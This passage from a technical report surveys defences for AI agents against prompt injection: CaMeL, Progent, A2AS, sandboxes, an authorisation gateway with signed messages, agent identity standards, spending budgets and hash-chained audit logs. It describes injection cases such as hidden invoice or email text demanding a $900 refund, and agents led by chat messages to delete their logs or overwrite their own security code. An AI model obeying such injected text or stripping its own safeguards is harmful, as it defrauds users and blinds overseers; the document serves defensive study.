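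Weak models can have trouble with CaMeL even without an attack. *CapLite* (2026) describes a Slack task in which CaMeL, running on the small model Qwen3-1.7B, called the model 30 times without using a single tool. Granite-4.2-8B returned no program. In a banking task with a planted attack, CaMeL on Qwen3-8B made no fraudulent transfer but stopped with an empty answer. These are individual cases from a paper that proposes a rival defence, so they do not show how often CaMeL fails. *ToolFence* (2026), which proposes another rival, found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences because it has to write and sometimes rewrite a program and call a second model to read the data.

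### Progent: rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop and puts a list of rules between the agent and its tools. A tool call has a name and typed arguments, so a short program can check it against a rule, which it could not do with the model's free-form reasoning. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Progent first checks the rules that forbid calls, and it blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, the agent receives an error that explains why and can continue with the rest of the task.

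Writing a new list for every request would be tedious, so a language model does it. It writes the first list from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text arrives, and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that a list P allows, a new list P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A new list of permitted calls can take effect without approval only if it allows nothing that the old list forbids. An SMT solver, a program that decides logical questions of this kind, compares the two lists. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance.

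How much this protects the plumber's customer depends on the first list. If that list allows payments only to a saved account, the fraudulent email can at most trigger a request for approval. If it allows payments to anyone, a new rule that allows payments only to the fraudster counts as narrowing permissions, so it takes effect without approval. Progent's rules check an argument's value, while CaMeL's labels record where the argument came from.

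Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, and report that it preserved the agents' ability to complete legitimate tasks on both. AgentDojo contains banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with planted attacks, and ASB has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, their extension of AgentDojo to groups of agents.

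| Defence | Test set | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, first list only | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 2.5% | Shi and colleagues |
| Progent, with updates | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | Shi and colleagues |
| Progent, with updates | ASB | 70.3% | 3.9% | Shi and colleagues |
| CaMeL in each agent | MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.2% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
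| CaMeL with separate channels | MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% | 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

The tests used different models and tasks, so the table does not rank the two defences. The Progent results also provide little evidence about its formal guarantee, because Shi and colleagues imitated a careless user by having the system approve every request for wider permissions, so the solver's comparison prevented nothing. The low attack rates came from a language model that mostly wrote sensible rules and from software that enforced them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result could lead to an update that loosens the rules. The approval step prevents this only if the approver sometimes refuses.

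Some attacks can succeed using only permitted tool calls. Shi and colleagues exclude cases where an attacker persuades the agent to prefer one permitted product over another, or where the harm lies in the agent's written answer. Even a read-only web request can leak private data, because the address can carry that data to whoever runs the site. *CapLite* describes a Slack task in which an agent protected by Progent requested the attacker's address, while CaMeL did not. Shi and colleagues allowed non-sensitive, read-only tools for every task in their AgentDojo tests, and a general permission like that could let such a request through.

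### Asking the user

When the rules cannot settle a case, the software can ask the user. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) reports that OpenClaw includes an approval manager that holds high-risk calls until someone authorises them. Such prompts also interrupt harmless work. In one task without an attack, CapLite asked the user to confirm a Slack channel because its name appeared only in text the agent had fetched.

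People tire of such prompts, so a good system shows few of them. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates to the rules needed approval. The wording also matters. Pirch and colleagues recommend permissions that are specific, understandable and tied to behaviour the user can observe. Someone who sees only "Pay this account?" will probably approve the fraudster's number, because few people remember their plumber's account number. A better prompt would show the saved account beside the new one and explain that the new one came from an email. Software that tracks the origin of data can write that prompt, but a payment service that receives only the final call lacks the information to do so.

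### A2AS: authenticated prompts

Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *A2AS* that restructuring an application around a design like CaMeL is often impractical. They instead propose marking the text that enters the prompt. An "authenticated prompt" wraps each input in a tag that identifies its source and contains a short fingerprint computed from details such as the input's origin and content. The agent software checks the fingerprint before the model reads the text, and it can reject an altered input and log the request. A separate "behaviour certificate" lists the tools, files and commands an agent may use, and the software enforces this list in code. Other parts of A2AS depend on the model following instructions in the prompt to distrust tagged text.

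A2AS includes an example much like the plumber's invoice, in which hidden text tells an assistant to replace a supplier's bank account. The fingerprint could reveal that someone altered the invoice after it entered the system, but an invoice that was fraudulent on arrival would have a valid fingerprint. Even detecting alterations requires a secret key, because otherwise anyone who can change the text can compute a matching fingerprint. A certificate that limits the agent to reading would block the fraudulent payment, but it would also block every legitimate one. The fingerprints may be more useful after an attack, for tracing which email led to which call. Neelou and colleagues report no measured attack rates, and they acknowledge that small models may not follow the security instructions reliably.

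### The agent software as an operating system

CaMeL, Progent and A2AS all rely on the check being intact and on the tool it approves being the tool that runs. Pirch and colleagues compare agent software to an operating system's kernel, and their comparison shows why this reliance can fail. Programs on an ordinary computer read files through a fixed set of requests to the kernel. But an agent may have several programs that do the same job, and a malicious extension can replace one of them or change where the machine looks for it. The check would then approve a trusted tool by name while a different program ran. The threat is realistic, since the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party agent extensions in February 2026.

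Operating systems also keep programs out of one another's memory. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, tools shared the same model context, so one tool's output could influence the next tool call. They suggest giving each tool call a separate context that contains only the data it needs, and labeling any data that passes between calls. CaMeL does something similar by keeping fetched text away from the privileged model.

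Log files are another weak point. An operating system can make a log append-only, so that programs can add lines but not change old ones, and it can restrict which programs write to the log. Pirch and colleagues found that most agents instead use a simple JSON text file, which a malicious extension or tool can overwrite. To test this, they put a secret into an agent's session log and then sent the agent a chat message telling it to delete the log's contents. Only Nanobot withstood the attack. The attack still worked on OpenClaw and IronClaw when the team switched to GPT-5.5, although that model had blocked most of the other attacks on OpenClaw.

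### What investigators can recover

An unprotected log can still be good evidence if nobody has altered it. Gruber and Hilgert ran OpenClaw on a virtual machine, saved a copy of the disk after each action and compared the copies to see which files had changed. The session transcript was the most informative source. It contains the user's messages, each tool call with its arguments, and a matching result with a timestamp and an error flag. In the plumber's case, the bank's records would show only the payment, but an investigator with the transcript could also read the original request, the fraudulent email as the agent received it, and the account number in the payment call that followed.

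Backup copies of the configuration also show which permissions the agent had earlier, and messages that arrive through Telegram include the sender's user ID. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript but keeps it on disk. A runtime log records when tools start and finish, so if it lists a call that is missing from the transcript, someone may have edited the transcript. This comparison is possible only for a short time, because OpenClaw deletes runtime logs more than 24 hours old when its logger starts. An intruder who controls the agent's account could normally edit both the log and the transcript.

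Even an intact transcript has gaps. OpenClaw does not save the exact text the model received at each step, and some providers return only a summary of the model's reasoning. Repeating a request does not reliably fill these gaps. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder under the same conditions, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks. Investigators may therefore be unable to establish why an agent acted as it did, even though its local files often show what it did.

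### Separating the check from the agent on one machine

An intruder who can edit the log can often disable the access check too. In one of Pirch and colleagues' attacks, a chat message led OpenClaw to overwrite part of its own code, and after a restart the agent ran without the security measures it had deleted. A CaMeL interpreter or a list of Progent rules inside the same program would be just as exposed. However, the check can run in a separate process and under a separate account from the agent, even on the same machine.

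NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a program can reach, so it gives some evidence of what separation achieves. All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw alone, and 11 worked on NemoClaw. The sandbox stopped attempts to overwrite the agent's code, change its configuration, read secret values from its environment, steal credentials and fetch arbitrary web pages. Most of the attacks that still worked, such as reading another user's session or deleting the log, targeted things inside the sandbox with the agent. Sandboxing the whole agent protects the rest of the machine, but the log and other users' sessions need to be isolated separately.

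Operating systems already provide the means to separate the access check from the agent's tools. The tools could run under one system account, while the check, the credentials and the log belonged to another. The tools' account would have no right to change the rules, and the log would be append-only. Progent can already run as a separate proxy without changes to the agent's code, and an organisation could give that proxy its own account. In their experiments, Pirch and colleagues monitored agents from inside the Linux kernel, at a level the agents could not control. They had to extend the monitor to every new process and container an agent started, because a monitor attached only to the original process could have missed them.

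Gaps like this are the main practical difficulty. IronClaw restricts directly called tools to a workspace and a list of approved web addresses, but tools it reaches through MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, run outside that sandbox. Built-in tools can similarly bypass a gateway. Separate accounts do not protect against the machine's administrator, who can change the rules and rewrite the log. On a personal computer the administrator is usually the user, so an organisation that needs to enforce rules on that user must keep the policy on another machine.

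## The case for a gateway on a host the agent cannot control

A gateway on a separate machine keeps the access rules out of reach of anyone who takes over the agent's host. This design assumes that nothing on that host is reliable, including the model, the agent software and the user. The gateway therefore treats every tool call as if anyone might have caused it. It allows or refuses each call based on facts it can check itself, such as who last gave the agent an instruction, which tool the call names and what arguments it contains.

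aiAuthZ, Kodathala's gateway, has published code and tests, and one of the uses Kodathala has in mind for it is a support chatbot that can issue refunds. Suppose an online shop lets such an agent refund up to $100 at a time and $2,000 a day in total. Priya, a support worker, tells the agent to deal with a customer who wants $80 back for a broken kettle. At the bottom of the customer's email is an extra line, which claims that management has approved a goodwill refund of $900. Some models would ignore that line and others would act on it. The shop wants its losses to stay within limits either way.

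A gateway also saves work. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026, in public repositories for a single tool standard. A company whose agents use several models and many of these tools cannot easily maintain separate rules in each model and tool. Rules at a gateway cover every agent that connects through it, and the company can change them without retraining a model or updating the agents.

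### Authenticating the person

In aiAuthZ, each user shares a secret key with the gateway. When Priya sends her instruction, her chat program uses the key to compute a short code, called a tag, over five fields:

tag = HMAC( key; user, session, fingerprint of the message, single-use number, time )

HMAC is a standard way of computing a tag from a message and a key, so that only someone with the key can produce the right tag. If one character of the message changes, the tag no longer matches.

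The gateway first checks that the time is within 300 seconds of its own clock. It then computes its own tag and compares it with the one in the message. Finally, it checks that the single-use number is not in its list of numbers already seen. Without this last check, someone who intercepted Priya's message could send it again a minute later and start a second refund. If the shop runs several copies of the gateway, they need to share the list, or a message that one copy has already accepted could be replayed to another.

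Two more rules connect the message to the tool calls that follow. The first valid message in a session ties the session to Priya, and the gateway then rejects messages from anyone else. Each valid message becomes the session's active message for a limited time, and every tool call must include that message's identifier. The gateway attributes the refund to Priya by her signature, not by the name the agent software gives. The display-name trick from *Agents of Chaos* would fail because copying the owner's name does not give an impostor the owner's key.

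The line about management is unsigned, so it has no authority of its own. But if the model acts on it while working for Priya, the $900 call reaches the gateway under her identity. Kodathala acknowledges this. When an injected instruction runs under the current user's authority, only the rules on arguments and rates can limit it.

Shared keys also let the gateway compute Priya's tags, so its records cannot prove to an outside auditor that she, and not the gateway's operator, sent a disputed instruction. Kodathala suggests signatures made with a private key that only the user holds. These would remove the doubt but take longer to compute and require more key management.

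### Giving the agent its own identity

The shop also needs to know which agent made a call. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating an agent as a workload, the usual term for a running program with its own identity. The proposal is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, and its authors work at companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. It combines existing standards and adds no new protocol.

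Each agent receives one identifier and a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key, which it uses to prove that the identifier is its own. Before issuing the credential, the system can check what software the agent is running and where. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents because they usually last a long time, are hard to replace and don't identify who is using them.

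To act for Priya, the agent needs an access token. The draft uses OAuth, the framework behind the familiar web page that asks whether an app may use someone's account. Priya logs in through her browser and approves the request, and an authorisation server gives the agent a token. The agent never receives her password. A simplified token for the refund might contain these claims:

```
client_id:  support-agent-7
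sub:        priya
aud:        refund-service
scope:      refunds:write
exp:        10 minutes from now
```

The agent's identity is in "client_id" and the user's is in "sub", short for subject. The refund service can then require that both Priya and this agent have permission to issue refunds. It can also log which of Priya's agents made a call.

A gateway complicates mutual TLS, one common way of proving an agent's identity, in which the programs at each end of an encrypted connection show each other certificates. The gateway often ends the agent's connection and opens a new one to the refund service, which then sees the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. Kasselman and colleagues therefore also describe having the agent sign each request with its private key. The signature travels with the request through any number of intermediaries.

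Over the summer, an IETF working group on workload identity adopted the draft and replaced the July 2026 version with its own, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, according to the record for Kasselman and colleagues' document. The new draft is still a work in progress. The group's other documents, including those on the format of identifiers and credentials, were also drafts in June, according to the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*.

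Giving each agent its own identity is harder when a platform hosts many agents for each customer. Carleton (2026) writes in *Workload Authorization Grant* that the person who creates an agent usually isn't the person who can set up credentials at every service it will use, so all the agents end up sharing one credential. Carleton proposes that the platform sign a short statement about each agent. The customer's administrator would register the platform once, and services would then accept new agents the first time they appeared. The sample statement is valid for 300 seconds and describes a "Support Triage Agent" with the role "responder", and the service decides what a responder may do.

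To retire an agent, the platform stops signing statements for it, and its access ends when the last statement and token expire. Carleton works at Anthropic but presents this as an early personal draft that does not represent the company's position. Several sections of the draft are still placeholders. It covers only agents that act on their own behalf, so it would not be enough for an agent working for Priya.

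### Deciding on the refund

aiAuthZ checks a call against three kinds of rule. The first concerns roles. Each user is an owner, a member, a guest or a system account, and each tool has a list of the roles that may use it. The default rules refuse any tool that is not listed, and they deny members and guests the use of shell, file and email tools. If the shop allows members to issue refunds, Priya's call passes this check.

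The second kind restricts arguments. The published version can limit file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the size of anything written to disk. The refund agent would also need a maximum refund amount, which is the same kind of rule. With a $100 maximum, the gateway would allow the $80 refund and refuse the $900 one. It would return a short reason with the refusal, as it does when a role is not on a tool's list.

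The third kind limits how often the agent may use a tool. A limit of 20 refunds a day, at no more than $100 each, would keep the daily total within $2,000, but a count is a crude substitute for a budget. After 20 refunds of $30, the agent would have to stop with $1,400 unspent. aiAuthZ also counts calls in fixed periods, so an attacker could make 20 refunds just before midnight and 20 just after, for a total of $4,000 within minutes.

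The rules are on the gateway, and the agent has no credentials to read or change them. Preventing changes is the stronger protection. Keeping the rules unreadable has some value, since an attacker who knew about the $100 limit could ask for $99. But someone who can make repeated requests could find the limit by trial and error, especially if each refusal comes with a reason.

The role check and the $100 limit cannot establish whether the customer deserves a refund. A dishonest customer could claim that a working kettle was broken, and the gateway would approve the $80 refund. CaMeL's labels would show that the claim came from an email, but the gateway receives only the finished call. If the gateway can look up the order, it can require that the money go back to the card used for the order and that the amount not exceed the price, but it still cannot check whether the kettle is broken.

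### Asking for a larger refund

When $900 is the right amount, the agent needs approval from someone with more authority. A pop-up in the agent's own window is weak approval, because software on that host could display something misleading or report a click that never happened. Kasselman and colleagues say that such a confirmation is not authorisation in itself and has to lead to a grant from the authorisation server. The server could, for example, send a notification to a manager's phone and issue a token only after the manager accepts. Kasselman and colleagues also note that the existing protocol for this does not fit well when an agent needs confirmation partway through a task.

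The token can be limited to the transaction that was approved. An ordinary access token works for many transactions until it expires, so a thief who finds one in a log file could use it for a different refund. Kasselman and colleagues recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token when a request passes between the small programs that make up a service. A transaction token can include the amount and a unique identifier, so a token for an $80 refund could not be used for an $800 one.

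### The current rules for tool servers

The 28 July revision of the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the rules for tools that agents reach through the protocol (MCP). Suppose the shop's order records and refund tool are on one MCP server, and the agent has a token that only lets it read orders. If the agent tries to issue a refund, the server should return an error naming the permission the agent lacks. The agent's software can then request a new token with that permission, and the authorisation server can ask Priya to approve it. The specification calls this a step-up.

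Each token is valid for only one server. The agent's software must name the intended server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other. If the refund server calls a payment processor, it must use a separate token rather than pass on the one it received, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). Without these rules, a hostile calendar server could request refunds with the token the agent sent it.

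These permissions, known as scopes, are often broad. A scope called "refunds:write" would cover both an $80 refund and a $900 one. The specification lets a server decide which scopes a call needs based on its arguments, so the shop could require a separate scope for refunds above $100. Tokens can also become broader through the step-up process. To avoid losing earlier permissions, the agent's software requests every scope it has previously requested plus any it now needs, so its requests grow over a long session. The authorisation server can still refuse them or issue short-lived tokens.

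Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes to authorisation in the July revision and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. Most clarify how to apply established OAuth practice when one agent deals with many servers and authorisation servers. For example, software must now check which authorisation server sent a response whenever the response identifies one.

Authorisation remains optional in MCP, so a tool server can comply with the standard without checking whether callers are authorised. MCP's authorisation rules also apply only to connections over HTTP, the protocol of the web. An MCP server that the agent software starts as a local program should instead take its credentials from the environment, the set of values an operating system passes to a program. Those credentials are then on the agent's host, and anyone who takes it over may be able to read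 them.

### Releasing credentials after approval

The agent never holds the passwords and API keys that aiAuthZ adds to its calls. It writes a placeholder, such as "payment-key", and a credential broker on the gateway replaces it with the real key after the gateway approves the call. Kasselman and colleagues require only that the model have no access to credentials.

The broker also affects where enforcement happens. By default, aiAuthZ only returns a decision, and the agent software carries out the call or drops it. In network access control terms, the gateway is the policy decision point, but the policy enforcement point is still on the untrusted host. Altered agent software with its own copy of the payment key could ignore a refusal. With forwarding and the broker switched on, the gateway adds the key and sends the call itself. If it refuses the $900 refund, the payment processor never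 receives a request with a valid key. Kodathala ranks the broker as the strongest of three measures against agents that bypass the gateway.

The gateway is an attractive target because it holds every user's key, the payment credentials and the rules. Kodathala acknowledges that an attacker who fully controls it defeats the design. Attackers have already targeted this kind of software. Kodathala cites a report that people downloaded backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package for routing requests to different model providers, about 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. A gateway has less code to protect than a general-purpose agent and doesn't need to run third-party extensions, but a break-in affects every agent that relies on it.

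### Metering and budgets

The gateway can measure both the tokens the shop's agents use and the actions they take. A provider needs the token count for billing, and the shop may want a quota so that a faulty agent cannot run up a large bill overnight. Agents can use many more tokens than appear in their replies, because the agent software resends the growing conversation to the model at every step. If a task starts with 6,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, five calls to the model send 6,000 + 7,000 + 8,000 + 9,000 + 10,000 = 40,000 tokens of input. A quota on the length of a single request would not cap this total.

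Nobody can tell in advance exactly how long a reply will be, so the gateway must reserve enough tokens for the input and the longest reply the request allows. For a request with 6,000 tokens of input and a maximum reply of 2,000, it reserves 8,000. If the reply is only 500 tokens, the gateway charges 6,500 and releases the other 1,500.

Refunds can work the same way. Let B be the daily budget, S the amount already spent and R the amount reserved for refunds in progress. The gateway approves a new refund of amount a only if

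S + R + a ≤ B

and it immediately adds a to R. When the payment processor confirms the refund, the gateway takes a out of R and adds the amount actually paid to S.

The reservation matters when two agents act at once. Suppose the shop has spent $1,900 of its $2,000 and two $80 refunds arrive together. If the gateway added each refund only to the amount already spent, both would pass and the total would reach $2,060. With reservations, the first refund raises R to $80, and the second fails because $1,900 + $80 + $80 is more than $2,000. The gateway has to check the budget and record the reservation in one indivisible operation, or both refunds could pass the check before it records either reservation.

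If the payment processor's reply is lost, the gateway cannot tell whether the customer received the money. If it releases the reservation, the shop may exceed its budget, and if the agent tries again, the customer may receive $160 instead of $80. It is safer to keep the $80 reserved until the gateway can check with the processor. Each refund should also have a unique identifier so that the processor can recognise a repeated request.

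*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) applies ideas from insurance to such budgets. Before an action runs, Chen's software estimates how costly it might be compared with a fixed safe alternative. If a limited reserve covers the estimate, the software sets the money aside and carries out the action. Chen calls this sequence "quote, bind, commit". If the reserve is too small, the software substitutes the safe alternative. For a refund above a set cap, the alternative is a draft for a person to approve.

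The cap does not rise with the reserve, because otherwise a shop with a large reserve could end up treating a $900 refund as a small one. But refunds at or below the cap are not charged to the reserve. With a $100 cap, nine $100 refunds would send out the same $900 without touching the reserve, so the shop would still need the plain daily total.

In a test with a real database, three models proposed actions through Chen's software, which prevented losses from all three when the reserve was small. This is not difficult, because a very small reserve blocks most actions that need one. More usefully, the test showed that the models differed in how many further actions they proposed after a refusal. Across the four settings Chen studied, the reserve needed to let half of the relevant actions through ranged from 289 to 6,457 units, so a reserve that works for refunds may be far too low or too high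 elsewhere.

Budgets also address a weakness of judging calls one at a time. An agent can make a series of calls that each pass but together do something nobody would have approved. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such combined effects and enforcement while the agent is running as the two main unsolved problems in authorisation for agents. A daily total solves the first problem for spending because dollar amounts can be added up. No equally simple total exists for an agent that reads one customer record after another, each with permission, and gradually assembles a list of everyone who lives alone.

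aiAuthZ records refusals as well as approvals in its tamper-evident log. It also issues a receipt for each user message it accepts, in the form of a QR code that contains a keyed tag. In 25 trials under each of eight conditions, including compression, cropping and a screenshot, the receipts verified 94% of the time on average, and the gateway accepted none of 25 forgeries made with the wrong key. A conventional signature attached to the image file verified only when the file was unchanged. Even unaltered QR receipts failed to verify in 8% of trials, though. The tag covers the user, the message identifier and the message's fingerprint, so Priya's receipt would show that the gateway accepted her instruction and not that the customer received $80.

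### Different safeguards for different customers

A gateway can also control access to the model. When a developer keeps a model's weights private and sells access as a service, every request passes through the developer's machines. The developer can check a customer's identity when they open an account and choose safeguards for that account. Suppose a company that tests banks' security and an anonymous user both ask for working code to exploit a known software flaw. The same weights could process both requests. For the anonymous user, a separate classifier would check the reply and block it. For the verified company, the gateway could apply a narrower filter, keep a fuller record and restrict the work to an agreed list of targets.

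The gateway authenticates each customer and looks up their tier before the model receives any text, so a prompt that claims to come from a verified security company does not change the customer's tier. SudoLM, by contrast, relies on a key in the prompt. The developer can also withdraw a customer's access at the next request, which is impossible with tiered weights.

Only safeguards outside the weights can vary in this way. A model trained to refuse all requests for exploit code will still refuse the verified company after a filter is switched off. The developer has to either train the model to be more permissive and rely on outside filters for everyone else, or maintain two versions of the weights. With the permissive model, a failure of the public filter exposes abilities that training would otherwise have suppressed. A credential stolen from a verified customer exposes the same abilities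 to whoever holds it, until it expires or the developer revokes it.

### What Kodathala's tests show

Kodathala put the aiAuthZ gateway behind the 15 models that had faced eight attack scenarios. Only one of those models had refused every attack. By the published counts, a model made the dangerous call at least once in 44 of the 116 combinations of model and scenario. The gateway blocked all of these calls, so no attack got through on any model. It also blocked all 12 dangerous calls in the separate test with long logs.

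These are the designer's own tests, and the 0% follows largely from how Kodathala set them up. Each scenario identified the caller as a non-owner and required a tool that the rules reserved for owners. Kodathala acknowledges this, calling it "immediate" that a rule denying a tool will deny it. The result still confirms that the code applied its rules correctly and that a weak model got no further than a strong one. The result applies only to calls that pass through the gateway.

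The gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds to reach a decision, compared with 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for a call to a model. The gateway's figure covers only its own processing. Reaching a gateway on another machine adds network time, which will often be longer than the decision but still far shorter than the model call. Kodathala quotes a median of 53 milliseconds for a similar system, the Open Agent Passport, but that includes looking up rules in a cloud registry, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

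Another test measured what signed messages add, using nine case studies based on *Agents of Chaos*. The full design blocked all nine attacks, a version with rules on arguments but no signed messages blocked four, and a version that only passed on delegated authority blocked none. In the five attacks the second version missed, someone posed as the owner and used a tool the owner was allowed to use. Without a reliable way to identify the sender, the rules have to permit or forbid that tool for everyone. Kodathala wrote the two weaker versions as simplified stand-ins for the Open Agent Passport and another published system, so the test compares components and is only weak evidence of how those products perform.

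The banking tasks in AgentDojo are closer to the refund case because the injected instruction and the user share one identity. Kodathala tested two models on 20 combinations of task and attack, with the gateway set to allow payments only to known payees. The test also included spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text in the prompt.

| Model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
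|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Spotlighting | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spotlighting | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | aiAuthZ | 0% | 80% | 40% |

No attack succeeded even without a defence, so the gateway had little room to improve security. It blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, including payments and two password changes. But it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 100% to 80% for both models. That one payment accounts for the whole drop, which implies there were only about five such tasks. Kodathala concedes that the gateway did more harm than good for a model that already resisted every attack.

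The same protection might interfere less with a refund agent's legitimate work, because a refund normally goes back to the card that paid for the order, which the shop already has on record. A bank has no such record of the right payee for a first payment, but its gateway could hold the payment for approval instead of refusing it.

The banking test also provides no evidence for moving the rules to another machine. Kodathala notes that any system with the same list of payees would have blocked the same calls, and Progent could enforce such a list on the agent's own host. A separate machine would make a difference if an attacker took over that host and tried to change the rules or steal the payment key. All the attacks in Kodathala's tests came through the model, including in a live trial where the gateway, on a separate virtual machine, refused a shell command from OpenClaw. The gateway has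 yet to be compared directly with CaMeL or Progent, and a comparison would need to include attacks on the host.

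## How a usage log is made tamper-evident

The gateway in the refund example records every call it allows or refuses, and the shop will check that log when someone disputes a refund. The log is good evidence only if nobody could have altered it unnoticed. The people with the strongest motive to alter it, such as an intruder on the machine or an employee who sent money to a friend, may also have the access they need. A tamper-evident log lets someone else discover the change afterwards, though it does not prevent it.

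### What one record contains

Suppose Priya's agent has just refunded $80 for the broken kettle. A useful record of that call could look like this:

| Field | Entry for the kettle refund |
|---|---|
| Who asked | Priya, with the identifier of her signed message |
| Agent and model | support-agent-7, its software version and the model's version |
| Action | Issue a refund |
| Arguments | A fingerprint of the order number, card and amount |
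| Decision | Allowed |
| Policy version | Refund rules, version 12 |
| Outcome | Paid, with the payment processor's reference |
| Time | 10:02:14 UTC |

The fingerprint is the output of a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns an input of any length into 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input produces an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output.

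Each field records something a reader may need later. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace every consequential action to a person and contest it afterwards, which requires the first field. The policy version matters because the shop may raise its $100 limit next week, and a reader has to judge today's refund by the rules that applied when it was made.

The IETF draft on agent identity that Kasselman and colleagues began has its own list of minimum fields, including the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action, the decision and the time. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the list omits the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. Without them, the same record would fit an $80 refund and a $900 one. A fingerprint of the arguments fixes this only if the shop also stores the arguments.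 An auditor can use the fingerprint to confirm that the stored copy is the original, but needs the copy itself to check the $100 limit.

When the gateway writes a record also matters. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, an Internet-Draft for a common log format, argues that a record written after an action cannot show that any check took place before it. The draft therefore requires each record to state whether it was written before, during or after the action. A refusal must be recorded before the action would have run. In systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the decision on any action that changes something outside the agent must also be recorded before the action runs. The kettle refund would then have two records, one for the decision and one for the outcome. If the payment processor's reply went missing, the log would contain an approval without an outcome.

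To get the same fingerprint for a record, two programs must start from exactly the same bytes. JSON, the text format most agents use for logs, allows fields in any order and several ways of writing the same number, so two copies of one record can have different fingerprints. Sharif's draft uses a standard form of JSON that removes these choices. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a binary format with fixed rules for the same purpose.

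### Audit records and debugging traces

Many developers already trace their agents with tools such as OpenTelemetry or LangSmith. A trace records prompts, replies, tool calls and timings, which helps a developer work out why an agent chose the wrong tool. The same organisation usually writes and reads the trace, and can edit it. That is fine for debugging, since a developer gains nothing by falsifying the trace, but an audit record has to be useful to a reader who does not trust the organisation that kept it.

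Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's written reasoning out of their audit records because its form changes between providers and versions, it may contain private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid storing it. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) instead defines a signed record of the entire conversation, including reasoning. The shorter record is enough to settle a dispute about whether a shop authorised a refund, but the longer one may help to explain why the agent requested it.

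Fixed fields also make a long log searchable. July's intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days, according to Brian Kuan, who wrote the open-source recorder halo-record and is cited in Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. Reading them at one a minute would take twelve days nonstop. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for one policy check. A text search of a plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search on the policy field returned only the correct record. They chose the query themselves and used a very basic log for comparison, so the policy-field search would probably have a smaller advantage over a good commercial product.

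### Linking the records

In a hash chain, each record's fingerprint depends on the fingerprint of the record before it. For record number i with contents rᵢ, the gateway computes

hᵢ = H( hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ rᵢ )

where H is the hash function and ‖ means that the parts are joined end to end. Kodathala uses this formula in aiAuthZ. The idea goes back to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents, according to *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recent logging system for agents.

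For example, a toy hash function could multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the refund in dollars, and keep the last three digits, with 1 as the initial fingerprint. The third of five refunds was $900, and the employee who sent it to a friend later changes the record to $90.

| Record | Refund | Original fingerprint | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 | 087 | 087 |
| 2 | $25 | 634 | 634 |
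| 3 | $900, changed to $90 | 338 | 528 |
| 4 | $40 | 406 | 736 |
| 5 | $15 | 857 | 167 |

If the employee changes only the amount, record 3 no longer matches its stored fingerprint, 338. If the employee then replaces 338 with 528, record 4 no longer matches its own fingerprint, which was computed from 338. To hide the change, the employee has to correct every later fingerprint, including the last. The toy function is too weak for real use, since a refund of $1,900 would also give 338, but with SHA-256 nobody can find a different record that gives the same fingerprint.

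aiAuthZ's checking program recomputes the chain from the beginning and reports the first break. It can tell whether a record number is missing, a link to the previous record is wrong, or a record does not match its own fingerprint.

### Keys that change and disappear

The employee can defeat the chain by recomputing it. Nothing in the formula is secret, so a short program can replace the last three fingerprints with 528, 736 and 167, and the new chain will pass every check. Only someone who had written down 857 earlier could detect the change.

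Bellare and Yee in 1997, and Schneier and Kelsey in 1998, described a defence that uses a secret key and changes it after every record:

tᵢ = MAC( kᵢ ; rᵢ )  and  kᵢ₊₁ = F( kᵢ )

A MAC, or message authentication code, is a keyed tag like the HMAC tags on Priya's messages. F is a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The recorder erases each key as soon as it has the next one. An auditor keeps the first key on another machine and can derive all the others from it.

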